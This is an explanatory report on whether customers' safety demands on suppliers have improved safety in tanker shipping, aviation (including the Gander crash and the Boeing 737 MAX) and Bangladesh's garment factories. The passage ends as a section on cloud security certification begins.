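Tanker accidents have fallen from a yearly average of about 78 in the 1970s to about six, according to figures from ITOPF, an organisation that tracks oil spills, cited in *Navigating the Human Factor* (Montenegro and Nylund, 2023). The volume of oil carried by sea more than doubled over roughly the same period. But double hulls became compulsory and governments tightened their own inspections during these decades, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much vetting contributed.

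The best attempt to separate these effects is Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij's *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (2011). It combines records of ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007 with government inspections in the United States and Australia and inspections from three industry vetting schemes. The dataset covers 515,194 arrivals, according to the working paper behind it (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2010).

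The economists used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a ship still afloat will be lost in the next period, based on characteristics such as its age and size and on whether it has been inspected. They measured the benefit of an inspection by comparing the ship's predicted chance of survival with and without it. They then converted this benefit into money using the insured value of the ship, its cargo and its liabilities, including liability for pollution. For example, if an inspection cut a tanker's yearly risk of loss from 1% to 0.8% and the insured values totaled $50 million, the inspection would save $100,000 on average.

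A government port inspection saved between $70,000 and $190,000 on average, depending on the type of ship. The medians were much lower, at $20,000 to $45,000, which suggests that much of the benefit came from a minority of risky or valuable ships. Industry vetting saved more than government inspection, especially on tankers.

Knapp and colleagues conclude that inspections cost little compared with what they could save. But an average over all inspections doesn't show what a third or fourth inspection of the same ship in one year would add. Much of the saving also goes to insurers and spill victims, while shipowners bear a large part of the cost.

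Selection bias is probably the more serious difficulty, as it was in the studies of Responsible Care. Oil companies mostly inspect ships they might want to hire, and the owner of a neglected tanker has little reason to seek a visit, so some of the safety attributed to vetting may be due to good captains. Government inspectors often single out ships that look dangerous, which biases the comparison in favour of vetting. Vetting still quite likely reduces losses, given how strongly crews and managers reacted to it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

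### Too many inspections, and a test everyone had seen

Under SIRE a tanker should need an inspection about every six months, but Stashower gives an average of 2.62 a year. Grbić and colleagues found that some oil companies demanded a new inspection even when a report was less than six months old. Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, put the cost of multiple inspections at $300 million a year, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Tanker vetting and issues of trust*. The article attributes the duplication to distrust. A company that may have to defend its choice of ship in court would rather rely on an inspection it commissioned itself.

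Vetting is also only one of 13 separate inspection regimes that Grbić and colleagues counted for tankers, including the operator's own audits. Many of these covered the same certificates and equipment. Two vetting inspections a year took about 20 hours, compared with 10 for the government's port inspections. Preparation takes even longer and falls on crews who are often already short of sleep.

There is some evidence that too many inspections can be counterproductive. In *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes*, Knapp and Franses (2006) used data on 183,000 government inspections and 11,700 accidents, and found that over-inspection could be associated with a higher probability of an accident. Inspections might tire crews, or inspectors might return more often to ships they already consider dangerous. Because the data covered government inspections, the result isn't direct evidence against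 oil companies' vetting.

In *Econometric analysis of ship life cycles*, Bijwaard and Knapp (2008) followed more than 50,000 ships over 29 years and arrived at similar advice. They concluded that fewer inspections, with better coordination and more data sharing, would do more to prevent costly accidents. They also wanted inspectors to work harder to make sure that owners fixed the faults already found.

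Another objection is that the crew can read every question before the inspector arrives, which is why Stashower calls SIRE an "open book test". This is helpful if it leads them to repair the equipment, but less so if they tidy the paperwork for one day and then go back to their usual habits. Stashower points out that inspectors concentrate on different things, which makes it harder to prepare for a particular one, but the list of questions was the same for everyone.

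OCIMF replaced the old programme with SIRE 2.0 on 2 September 2024. Software now compiles a different set of questions for each inspection from a larger library. Some are core questions and others rotate between visits, according to SureSIRE, a company that sells preparation for the inspections. The crew can study the whole library but can't know which part will come up. Inspectors record their findings on a tablet on board. They also pay more attention to how the crew work, for example whether an officer understands a procedure or is too tired to follow it. They can also note what a crew does well.

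Negative observations rose much less than many in the industry had expected. *SIRE 2.0 Initial Experience & Commercial Implications* (2024) warned that a typical inspection might produce 20 findings instead of five, and that nobody knew how customers would react. In a May 2026 interview with Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping magazine, Intertanko gave results from more than 7,200 reports by 108 member companies. Negative observations averaged 6.33 per inspection at the launch and 5.24 across 2025. On the core questions, which deal with the most serious risks, they fell by about 35–40% over the year.

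Intertanko represents the owners who used to complain about vetting, so its view that the new system is broadly working and not disproportionately burdensome carries some weight. The number of observations has fallen, which may mean that crews are running their ships more safely or that they are getting used to the new inspections. Human factors account for 37% of the negative observations, according to Maritime Trainer's *SIRE 2.0 Analysis*, and crews may behave differently during an announced visit than they do at night in mid-ocean.

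SIRE 2.0 has made less progress on duplication. The 2025 totals average about 2.4 inspections per ship, only slightly below Stashower's earlier figure. In OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Programme Survey 2024/25*, which collected 1,089 responses, users felt that the new programme led to more repeat inspections than the old one. Only 37% of the companies that commission inspections agreed that it reduced repeats, although few of these companies responded. Just 62% of them agreed that the reports accurately describe a ship's safety and operating standards, which may explain why some still prefer to send their own inspector.

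## Have airlines and other aviation customers raised safety standards?

Customers have raised safety standards both when airlines buy aircraft, parts and equipment from manufacturers and when armies, oil companies and other airlines buy flights or seats from the companies that operate them. Regulators have usually followed soon after. But airlines also wanted a new version of the Boeing 737 that their pilots could fly without expensive training, and Boeing's efforts to provide it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

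### Airlines and manufacturers as customers

Until the late 1960s, airlines overhauled many parts at fixed intervals because they assumed that parts became less reliable with age. Their own records showed that most parts did not, and that dismantling a working part could introduce new faults. In 1968, engineers from the airlines and Boeing developed a different method for the new 747, with the participation of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The method is called MSG, after their Maintenance Steering Group. The airlines' American trade association published the third version, MSG-3, in 1980, and manufacturers still use revised editions to plan the maintenance of new airliners.

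Under MSG-3, engineers from the airlines and the manufacturer first ask whether the crew would notice a failure and whether it would endanger the aircraft. They then look for a task that would prevent it, such as lubricating, inspecting or replacing the part. A reading light can stay in service until it breaks. A backup pump needs regular tests, because otherwise the crew might discover that it had failed only when the main pump failed too. If a failure threatens safety and no maintenance task makes it unlikely enough, the manufacturer has to redesign the part. Regulators review the resulting maintenance programme before any airline can use it.

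Two United Airlines engineers, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, reported in 1978 that the first maintenance programme for the older DC-8 had called for scheduled overhauls of 339 items. The DC-10 programme, whose planners used an early version of reliability-centred maintenance, called for seven. Airliners became much safer over the following decades, but better engines, training and cockpit warnings could account for most of that. Still, airlines seem to have cut a great deal of maintenance without making flying more dangerous. Their interest in lower costs helped safety, because an unnecessary overhaul is both expensive and a chance to make a mistake.

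Airlines' work on cockpit electronics had more to do with price than safety. In 1929 they set up Aeronautical Radio, Inc. (ARINC), and a committee of airline engineers later wrote standards under its name for the size, connectors and signals of equipment. If two manufacturers' radios fit the same rack and wiring, an airline can replace one with the other and make the suppliers compete for its business. Standard equipment may also improve safety because it is easier to install and maintain correctly, but there is little evidence of how much. Regulators decide separately whether the equipment is reliable enough to fly.

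Aircraft and engine makers are customers themselves, and they can't always judge a supplier's work by inspecting the finished part. A turbine disc heat-treated at the wrong temperature may look and measure the same as a good one but crack years later, so the engine maker has to check the supplier's oven, records and staff. Unlike the refinery that bought pipes from a welding yard, the engine maker has a strong reason to check, because a bad process produces a bad disc and regulators hold the engine maker responsible for the parts it buys.

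Since 1990 manufacturers have shared the work of auditing suppliers through Nadcap, a programme run by a non-profit body. Engineers from companies such as Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce write the checklists together. An auditor visits the supplier, and the customers' engineers then decide whether to accredit it. The decision is shared, unlike in SIRE, the tanker inspection scheme, so a supplier that fails can lose work from several large customers at once. Nadcap is usually judged by its numbers of audits and accreditations, which don't measure how many in-flight failures it has prevented.

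### The crash at Gander

On 12 December 1985 a DC-8 belonging to Arrow Air, an American charter airline, crashed just after take-off from Gander in Newfoundland, killing all eight crew and the 248 American soldiers they were flying home from peacekeeping duty in the Sinai. The Multinational Force and Observers, an international organisation that supervises the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, had chartered the flight, according to *Military Airlift* (1987), an inquiry by GAO, the US government's auditors. The US Defense Department had not chartered it, though the crash is often described as the department's failure.

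The Force had limited resources for checking airlines. It relied mainly on the FAA's inspections, and it treated approval by the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command as a sign that an airline was suitable for American troops. The Command also relied heavily on the FAA, which was short of inspectors, so both customers depended on checks that were less thorough than they seemed.

The Defense Department was nevertheless a major customer of Arrow. In one fiscal year the Command spent about $307 million on charters, including $33.7 million with Arrow, and it had used the aircraft dozens of times before it crashed. GAO found weaknesses throughout the Command's vetting. The Command had four people available to survey the airlines that wanted its business. Air Force staff inspected a tenth of each contractor's aircraft at seven military bases, but nobody at headquarters analysed the results. About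 78% of passengers leaving the United States on the Command's flights left from commercial airports, where there were no such inspections.

The Army's Military Traffic Management Command, which arranged charters within the United States, did even less. It had no survey for 23 of its charter airlines, or for more than three-quarters of a random sample of its air taxi operators. In one year, its inspectors flew on only four of its 1,089 charter flights. It collected comment forms from passengers but had left several months' worth unopened.

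Officials also waived some requirements when enforcing them was inconvenient. Air Force contracts specified 34 inches between rows of seats, partly so that passengers could get out in an emergency, but officials sometimes waived this rule when an airline called to say that moving the seats would delay a flight. Total made a similar mistake when it broke its own rules on hiring tankers to use the *Erika*.

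Both commands had found fault with Arrow before the crash, but mostly over comfort and punctuality. The Air Force surveyed it again in 1983 after complaints about bad service and dirty aircraft. In October 1984 the Army barred it for 90 days because of delays, faulty air conditioning, broken seats and dirty lavatories. Earlier that year, an FAA inspection had found about 25 problems in areas such as maintenance records, training and aircraft weight calculations. The FAA said Arrow corrected these, but later fined it $34,000 for other violations without telling the Air Force. After the crash, inspectors found 49 more irregularities, and Arrow grounded ten aircraft because they contained unapproved parts.

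Nobody knows for certain why the aircraft crashed, so we can't conclude that better vetting would have saved the soldiers. GAO's *Military Airlift* (1990) reports that five of the nine members of the Canadian Aviation Safety Board thought ice on the wings was the most probable cause. The other four blamed a fire on board and a loss of power. A former judge of Canada's Supreme Court reviewed the evidence and thought it supported neither conclusion.

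Investigators more easily established that the crew had underestimated the weight of the passengers and their belongings. The crew had assumed an average of 170 pounds for each passenger with hand luggage, but the soldiers were carrying a lot of equipment, and investigators put the real average at 220 pounds or more. The total difference was about 12,000 pounds, which could have led the crew to take off too slowly. A customer is well placed to prevent this kind of mistake because it knows who its passengers are and what they are carrying.

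### Congress regulates the customer

The Defense Department began its own inquiry immediately. Its *Passenger Airlift Policies and Procedures Review* (1986) said the department was "not a substitute for FAA", but argued that it owed its travellers special care because a soldier can't choose another airline or stay at home. The review recommended regular surveys, more inspections and a board with the power to stop using an airline.

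In November 1986 Congress made much of this compulsory, in a law that places most of its duties on the customer. The U.S. Code's *Charter air transportation of members of the armed forces* bars the Secretary of Defense from hiring a charter airline for troops unless the airline meets the government's safety standards, has at least 12 months' experience of similar flights and passes a technical evaluation. Officials must survey the airline on site at least every two years and evaluate its performance every six months. They must inspect each aircraft in the 72 hours before an international charter leaves the United States, or during the flight. If no Defense Department representative is available, the senior officer on board can order the troops off an aircraft that the officer thinks is dangerous.

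The law also created the Commercial Airlift Review Board, which decides whether to exclude airlines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense Commercial Air Carrier Quality and Safety Review Program* (1997) sets out how the board worked in the 1990s. After a fatal accident, even on a flight unrelated to the military, two senior members decided at once whether to suspend the airline, without having to warn it first. The airline could then have a hearing, where it had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it was safe. A suspended airline could return once it had fixed the problem and taken steps to prevent a repeat.

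The same regulation describes its requirements as "customer-developed" and calls for airlines to do more than the regulator's minimum. For example, the captain and first officer on a military charter needed at least 250 hours of combined experience on that type of aircraft, unless the type was new to the company. Airlines had to use actual weights for passengers and cargo. Inspectors also judged whether managers put pressure on crews.

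The department sometimes went further than the regulator even before the law passed. In April 1986 it told the FAA that it had temporarily stopped using an airline with serious safety problems, for which the FAA had imposed a record $9.5 million in penalties. On the same day the FAA told the department that the airline had fixed its procedures enough to fly safely. As a customer, the department could wait until it was satisfied, without the legal grounds a regulator needs to close an airline.

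By 1990 the Air Force had extended its inspections to more than 150 commercial airports, and five teams surveyed the airlines. GAO lists only one of its recommendations as not implemented, a study of whether 12 months of experience was enough. These changes improved vetting, but there is no good estimate of how many accidents they prevented. Flights for the military already had relatively few accidents before the Gander crash, so even a large fall in risk could take years to show in the accident record.

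The department's leverage comes partly from a bargain over wartime transport. GAO's *Military Airlift* (2013) explains that airlines promise aircraft for military operations in exchange for business in peacetime. The department also depends on the airlines, so it can exclude one but not most of them. In the 1980s, it planned to use commercial airlines for about 95% of its passengers in a war. Its review also called for every charter airline to earn at least 60% of its revenue elsewhere. This gives the airline less to fear from exclusion, but it also means that other customers have been willing to pay for its flights.

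### Shared audits and offshore helicopters

Airlines also buy flights from each other. An airline may sell seats on a partner's flight under its own name, and passengers will probably blame it if the partner crashes. Airlines used to do their own audits of these partners. In 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade association, launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) so that airlines could share the results of one audit. Independent firms examine an airline's management, flying, maintenance and other operations, and an airline that passes normally stays on IATA's register for two years.

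Customers are only one source of pressure on airlines to pass the IOSA audit. IATA made registration a condition of membership, which is industry self-regulation, and the American government expects its airlines to check the safety of foreign partners that carry passengers under their names.

Airlines on the register usually have a lower accident rate than other airlines, often about half, according to IATA's figures. Large airlines with modern jets and competent national regulators are more likely to join, so selection could explain much of the gap, as with Responsible Care and the tanker inspections.

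Comparing similar airlines before and after their first audit would be fairer, but it would require a great many airlines. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year and has one accident per million flights would have an accident every ten years on average. If the audit halved that risk, the average would become one every twenty years, and it would take decades to notice the difference at a single airline.

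Oil companies have a more direct interest in the safety of the offshore helicopters they hire, because most of the passengers are their own workers and contractors. They often write contracts that require equipment and training beyond the legal minimum, and they audit the operators or share audits. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers publishes recommended practices that companies can write into contracts.

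Helicopter operators in the North Sea and their oil company customers introduced vibration monitoring before the regulator required it. In 1986 a gearbox failure brought down a helicopter near Shetland and killed 45 people returning from an oil field. In the early 1990s the operators, with support from the oil companies, began to fit sensors that could detect unusual vibration in gearboxes and other parts. The British regulator made such systems compulsory on larger helicopters in 1999. The systems don't catch every fault. A helicopter fitted with one crashed off Norway in 2016 after its gearbox failed, killing 13 people.

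### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner from the 1960s, with larger and more efficient engines. Many of its buyers already flew the previous version, the 737 NG, and wanted pilots to move between the two with as little training as possible. The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

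Airlines had good commercial reasons to avoid training in simulators. Only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide in January 2020, and Southwest Airlines had three of them for nearly 10,000 pilots. Training every pilot in them would have taken many months and kept new aircraft on the ground. Boeing therefore aimed for training that pilots could do on a computer, and the FAA eventually approved a course that took about two hours.

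In its December 2011 contract with Southwest, the first American buyer of the MAX, Boeing agreed to pay the airline $1 million for each MAX delivered if pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also pay the direct cost of training beyond ten hours. By October 2019 Southwest had received 34 aircraft, ordered 246 more and taken options on another 115. The $1 million payments would have totaled $395 million if Southwest had bought them all.

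The two managers who led the MAX programme told the committee they were largely unaware of this contract, so we can't assume it determined particular design decisions. Boeing had also made the same promise to other airlines. In July 2014 it announced that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA reached a provisional decision.

The promise made new features a commercial risk. One was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added because the larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. In May 2013 the programme's chief engineer listed MCAS among the threats to the training goal. Boeing employees soon discussed how to present it, and one wrote that if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be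 greater certification and training impact". Boeing described it to the FAA as an addition to an existing system.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not find out until after the first crash. In 2015 the group had worried about other parts of the MAX and believed that at least one of them would require simulator training, but it later accepted that Boeing had resolved these concerns. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's approval, as Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes, so most pilots could not have prepared for an MCAS failure.

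Boeing had a warning that this might matter in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Under the certification rules, a failure that severe calls for special safeguards in the design. Boeing instead assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, classed the failure as less serious and never told the FAA about the session. According to the committee, no specific rule required Boeing to report it.

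On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157. On both flights, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The airlines' wish to avoid simulator training was only one of many causes of the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor at a time, and the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair company had supplied a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, and mechanics missed the error when they installed it. The crew of the previous flight had survived the same fault, but their captain left important details out of the maintenance log.

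A warning light for disagreement between the two sensors should have worked on every MAX, but it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Lion Air had not bought the display. Boeing knew about the defect and kept delivering the aircraft without telling customers. Customers might have insisted on a repair if they had known, although Boeing and the FAA did not consider the warning critical to safety.

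Still, the committee thought the training goal affected safety more than any other objective of the programme. The goal also discouraged Boeing from adding a backup method of estimating airspeed, partly because of the cost and partly because the method might have led to simulator training. According to a 2015 FAA memo, manufacturers commonly ask for minimal pilot training because of the cost to their customers. So the pressure was not unique to Southwest, though its contract made the incentive unusually clear.

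Customers press suppliers on the costs they bear themselves, and airlines pay for every hour of pilot training. Airlines also wanted a safe aircraft, but they assumed that Boeing and the FAA had made sure of that, much as the peacekeeping force at Gander had trusted other people's inspections. They couldn't demand a second sensor for a system they had barely heard of. At least one airline did want simulator training for its MAX pilots, shortly after the aircraft entered service in 2017. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked it out of this, and later boasted that this kind of work had saved Boeing a "sick amount" of money. Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots in January 2020, ten months after the second crash.

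## What did clothing brands achieve in Bangladesh's factories?

After 2013, clothing brands pushed well over a thousand factories in Bangladesh to fix dangerous buildings. They did so even though the buildings endangered the factories' workers, not the brands or their shoppers, and did not make the clothes any worse. The brands acted under public pressure after a disaster, and many of them signed a contract that let trade unions hold them to their promises.

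### What the audits left out

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. Brands had already checked factories in the building through social audits, which compare working conditions with a brand's code of conduct. A few months before the collapse, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland audited one of these factories, Phantom Apparel, for a member of a compliance scheme shared by many brands. According to *More for show than safety*, by the human rights group ECCHR, the auditors' task did not include the building's structure, yet their report described the construction quality as good.

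Bureau Veritas, which had audited for the Canadian retailer Loblaw, had no express instructions to assess the structure either, and social auditors are not structural engineers, according to BTW Media's summary of a Canadian court case. A brand could therefore truthfully say it had audited its suppliers even if nobody had checked whether the floors could carry the machines.

A wider checklist would not have been enough. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and activists, auditors had also approved the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan, where a fire killed more than 250 workers in September 2012, and the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh, where a fire killed at least 112 two months later. Bars on the exits and windows had trapped the workers at Ali Enterprises, and an auditor can notice bars without engineering training.

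Factories also had little to lose by failing an audit. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* points out that brands enforced price, volume, delivery date and quality by contract, but not their codes of conduct. It quotes the remark that "there is no greater power than a purchase order". Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) cites research by Amengual and Distelhorst on suppliers of the American retailer Gap that scored above and below the pass mark. A failing grade improved compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders.

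### A contract between brands and unions

Campaigners had proposed a binding agreement on factory safety before the Rana Plaza collapse. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap joined the talks but announced in October 2012 that it would keep to its own monitoring. After the collapse, 40 brands signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

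Each brand first had to sort its Bangladeshi suppliers into tiers. The factories that together made at least 65% of the brand's volume in Bangladesh had to accept full inspections and repairs, and the most important of these also had to accept safety training. Occasional suppliers got a limited inspection, but had to make repairs like the rest if it revealed a high risk.

A chief inspector independent of the brands, unions and factories chose the engineers and directed their work. The brands paid for this work, up to $500,000 a year each, so a factory could not choose a lenient inspector. Managers and workers' representatives received the report within two weeks of the visit. The public could read it within six weeks, together with the factory's repair plan.

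If a factory refused to cooperate, the brands that had signed the Accord had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. An excluded factory could not sell to any signatory. Suppose a factory sells a tenth of its output to each of ten brands. If one brand leaves, the factory loses 10% of its sales, perhaps less than the price of new fire doors, and another brand might take the spare capacity. If seven of the ten have signed, refusing to fit the doors would cost it 70% of its sales. The signatories also have less reason to fear that a competitor will buy cheaply from a factory they have left.

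The contract also placed duties on the brands. They had to maintain their orders from the main factories for two years where this was commercially viable, and negotiate terms that made repairs affordable. If a factory closed for repairs, the brands had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months.

Disputes went to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Either side could appeal the committee's decision to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. In 2016 the two global unions took two brands to arbitration, alleging that they had failed to get factory repairs done on time and to help make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. Workers therefore had representatives who could enforce the brands' promises,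 unlike the neighbours of chemical plants under Responsible Care or fishermen under the tanker inspection scheme.

Several large American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration. They set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target and accounted for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh. The Alliance also required inspections, repairs and training, and a factory that failed lost the business of every member. But its members made fewer binding commitments, including about paying for repairs.

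The Alliance set looser terms for its members than the Accord did, but it was no more lenient with factories. It had 600–700 suppliers and suspended 179 factories in five and a half years. The Accord had excluded 96 by March 2018, when it covered 1,621. The Alliance's suppliers may have been worse, so these figures don't show which scheme worked better.

### Hazards and deaths

*Binding Power* (Anner 2018) gives the fullest count of repairs. By March 2018 the Accord's engineers had identified 131,953 hazards in the factories it then covered, and had verified the repair of 97,235, or 74%. In 2013, 97% of the factories had lockable or collapsible gates that could block an escape. By 2018, 96.5% of factories had dealt with the problem. The engineers also found 50 buildings so weak that everyone had to leave temporarily. Those evacuations may matter more than all the repairs, because any of the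 50 buildings might have collapsed as Rana Plaza did.

Progress on larger jobs was slower. In March 2018, about five years into the programme, 1,247 factories were behind their original schedule, 823 lacked fire detection and alarm systems that met the standard, and 286 had not correctly carried out their plans for managing the load on their buildings. Some of the apparent delay came from new factories, which kept joining with a full list of repairs to make.

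Anner gives no comparable figures for factories outside the Accord, so we can't say exactly how many repairs the Accord caused. The government and the ILO were also promoting safety at the time. But it is hard to believe that nearly all these owners would have removed their gates unprompted, when so few had done so before 2013.

Deaths are harder to interpret because a few events dominate the totals. According to Boudreau, the disasters of 2012 and 2013 killed at least 1,260 workers at exporting factories. Labour organisations counted at least 128 deaths in the year before Rana Plaza, at least 112 of them in the Tazreen fire. Bangladesh's garment industry has now gone more than a decade without another disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza, which is encouraging. Even the Independent Institute, an American think tank that published a critique of the agreements, accepts that the reaction to the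 collapse may have led factories to adopt higher safety standards. However, some of the time without a comparable disaster could be luck.

The schemes also missed some dangers. In July 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected under a programme that did not cover boilers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* reports that the Accord then began a pilot to include boilers, because neither government inspectors nor social auditors were checking them well enough.

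### An experiment with safety committees

Boudreau tested one part of the Alliance's work with a randomised experiment. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required a safety committee of workers and managers in every factory with at least 50 workers. Owners feared the committees would lead to collective bargaining, and the government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules. Few factories complied even then, so the Alliance decided to enforce the law itself.

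The Alliance introduced its programme in stages, so Boudreau could choose at random which factories went first. The sample was 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In each of 41 factories, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days, approved a plan of action and monitored the committee intensively for six months. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence of its progress moved closer to suspension. The other 43 factories joined the programme after the study. Researchers visited each factory at the start, after about five months and after nine or ten months.

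At the second visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had done a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Overall compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher, a modest gain compared with how much factories typically differ. An index of safety, based partly on an inspection of the factory floor, rose by about 0.16 standard deviations. Visits to factory clinics fell by 15–16%, though only 62 factories had usable records. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, probably because workers became more willing to report minor ones, which is a good reason not to judge suppliers by reported injuries alone.

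Boudreau found no sign that factories paid for the improvements by cutting wages or jobs, and productivity did not suffer. But almost all the benefit went to factories that were already fairly well managed. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in those factories and by only 0.08 in the others, where workers also became less satisfied with their jobs. The threat of losing orders may do little to raise compliance in a factory whose managers don't know how to improve it.

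Several months after the intensive monitoring ended, the gain in compliance had lasted, but the gain in safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant. The Alliance's own checks were unreliable. It had recorded completed risk assessments at 13 factories where Boudreau's team found that the committee had not done one, and a couple of these factories had falsified the record.

Both groups of factories were already under the Alliance's building inspections, so the experiment doesn't measure what those inspections achieved. The committees did not speed up building repairs, and Boudreau says the study can't be used to tell whether the committees prevent deaths or large disasters. The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review or block it. The experiment remains some of the best evidence in any industry that customers can change a supplier's conduct, because the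 factories that faced the extra pressure were chosen at random.

### Wages, jobs and exports

Critics worried that factories would recover the cost of safety from their workers. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compared garment workers with other workers, in districts with many export factories and in other districts, before and after Rana Plaza. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10%. These gains reflect everything that followed the disaster, including a 77% rise in the garment industry's minimum wage, so not all of them can be attributed to the brands.

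The wage result also depends on the method. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, compared garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in other industries and found that women's wages had fallen by about 20% three years after the collapse. The published version reports no harm to wages.

There is more reason to worry about jobs. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) estimates that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. The paper compares Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison cases that represents the country without the disaster. Total garment employment did not noticeably fall, so most of the lost jobs would be ones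 that were never created. The estimate covers the whole reaction, including the higher minimum wage, and its accuracy depends on how well the synthetic control represents Bangladesh. But even half that loss would be a serious harm in a poor country, and supporters of the agreements should probably give it more weight than they do.

Factories that complied gained little commercially. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) compared 179 firms in the Accord or the Alliance with 143 firms outside them. Productivity rose, but the effects on profit and access to export markets were not significant. *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?* (Ahsan and Iqbal, 2025) found in preliminary results that complying factories adopted more cost-saving technology but did less to improve the quality of their clothes.

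### Who paid for the repairs?

The factories paid for most of the repairs, despite the Accord's promise to make them affordable. None of the managers interviewed for an article on the LSE's blog had received a loan or other help. The brands did pay for the inspections, which cost about $11 million a year, and unions could sometimes make them contribute more through arbitration. But the clause on affordability specified no sum, which made it much harder to enforce than a deadline for fitting fire doors.

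Meanwhile, the brands kept pressing for lower prices. Anner found that the price American importers paid for cotton trousers from Bangladesh, its main garment export to the United States, fell by 13% between 2013 and 2017. Cotton prices don't explain the fall, because they rose by 22% in the last two years of that period while trouser prices fell by 11%. In Anner's survey of 223 factories, profit margins had shrunk by 13.3% since 2011, and the average time to make and ship an order had dropped from 93 days to 86. A brand's buyers could therefore make it harder for a factory to pay for the improvements that the brand's safety staff demanded.

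Tight deadlines also encourage factories to pass work to subcontractors, many of them in small, crowded premises that no brand inspects. The two schemes covered 60–70% of the sector, but that share probably leaves out many of these workshops. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly, cited in the 2020 paper, estimated that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories were unregistered subcontractors. The Accord required brands to disclose their subcontractors, and buyers seem to have become warier of suppliers that use them. The move away from subcontracting may have protected workers in the large factories but put others out of work.

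### Resistance and the successor agreements

The government and the main association of garment manufacturers opposed extending the Accord beyond its first five years. Owners resented paying for repairs that foreign customers had ordered, and the government had reason to dislike a private body that could shut a factory out of its largest markets. The brands and unions nevertheless agreed in 2017 to continue, and a second agreement took effect in 2018. After a long dispute in the Bangladeshi courts, the Accord handed its local work to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners run the council together. The handover gave the programme local support, but owners now help to govern the body that inspects their factories.

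The Alliance closed as planned at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon. Ahsan and Iqbal report that Nirapon left Bangladesh in 2021, although Boudreau describes it as still operating in 2023, perhaps from abroad.

The Accord's successor, called the International Accord since 2021, now also covers Pakistan. The current agreement took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for three more, so brands and unions did not have to renegotiate it in 2026. In September 2026 the International Accord (2026) announced that 300 brands had signed, more than ever before. They buy from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

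Some factory buildings are still dangerous, and the state now does some of the enforcement. In July 2026 Bangladesh's factory inspectorate halted production at three garment factories over building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). The agreement still does not cover pay. In November 2026, after protests over the minimum wage, the Clean Clothes Campaign was asking brands to support the workers who make their clothes (Lawler, 2026, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*).

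## Have customers' certification demands made cloud services more secure?

Customers' demands have made security certification common among cloud companies, but there is little good evidence that it prevents break-ins. In 2023, hackers read the email of senior American officials through a Microsoft service that the government's own security programme had approved.

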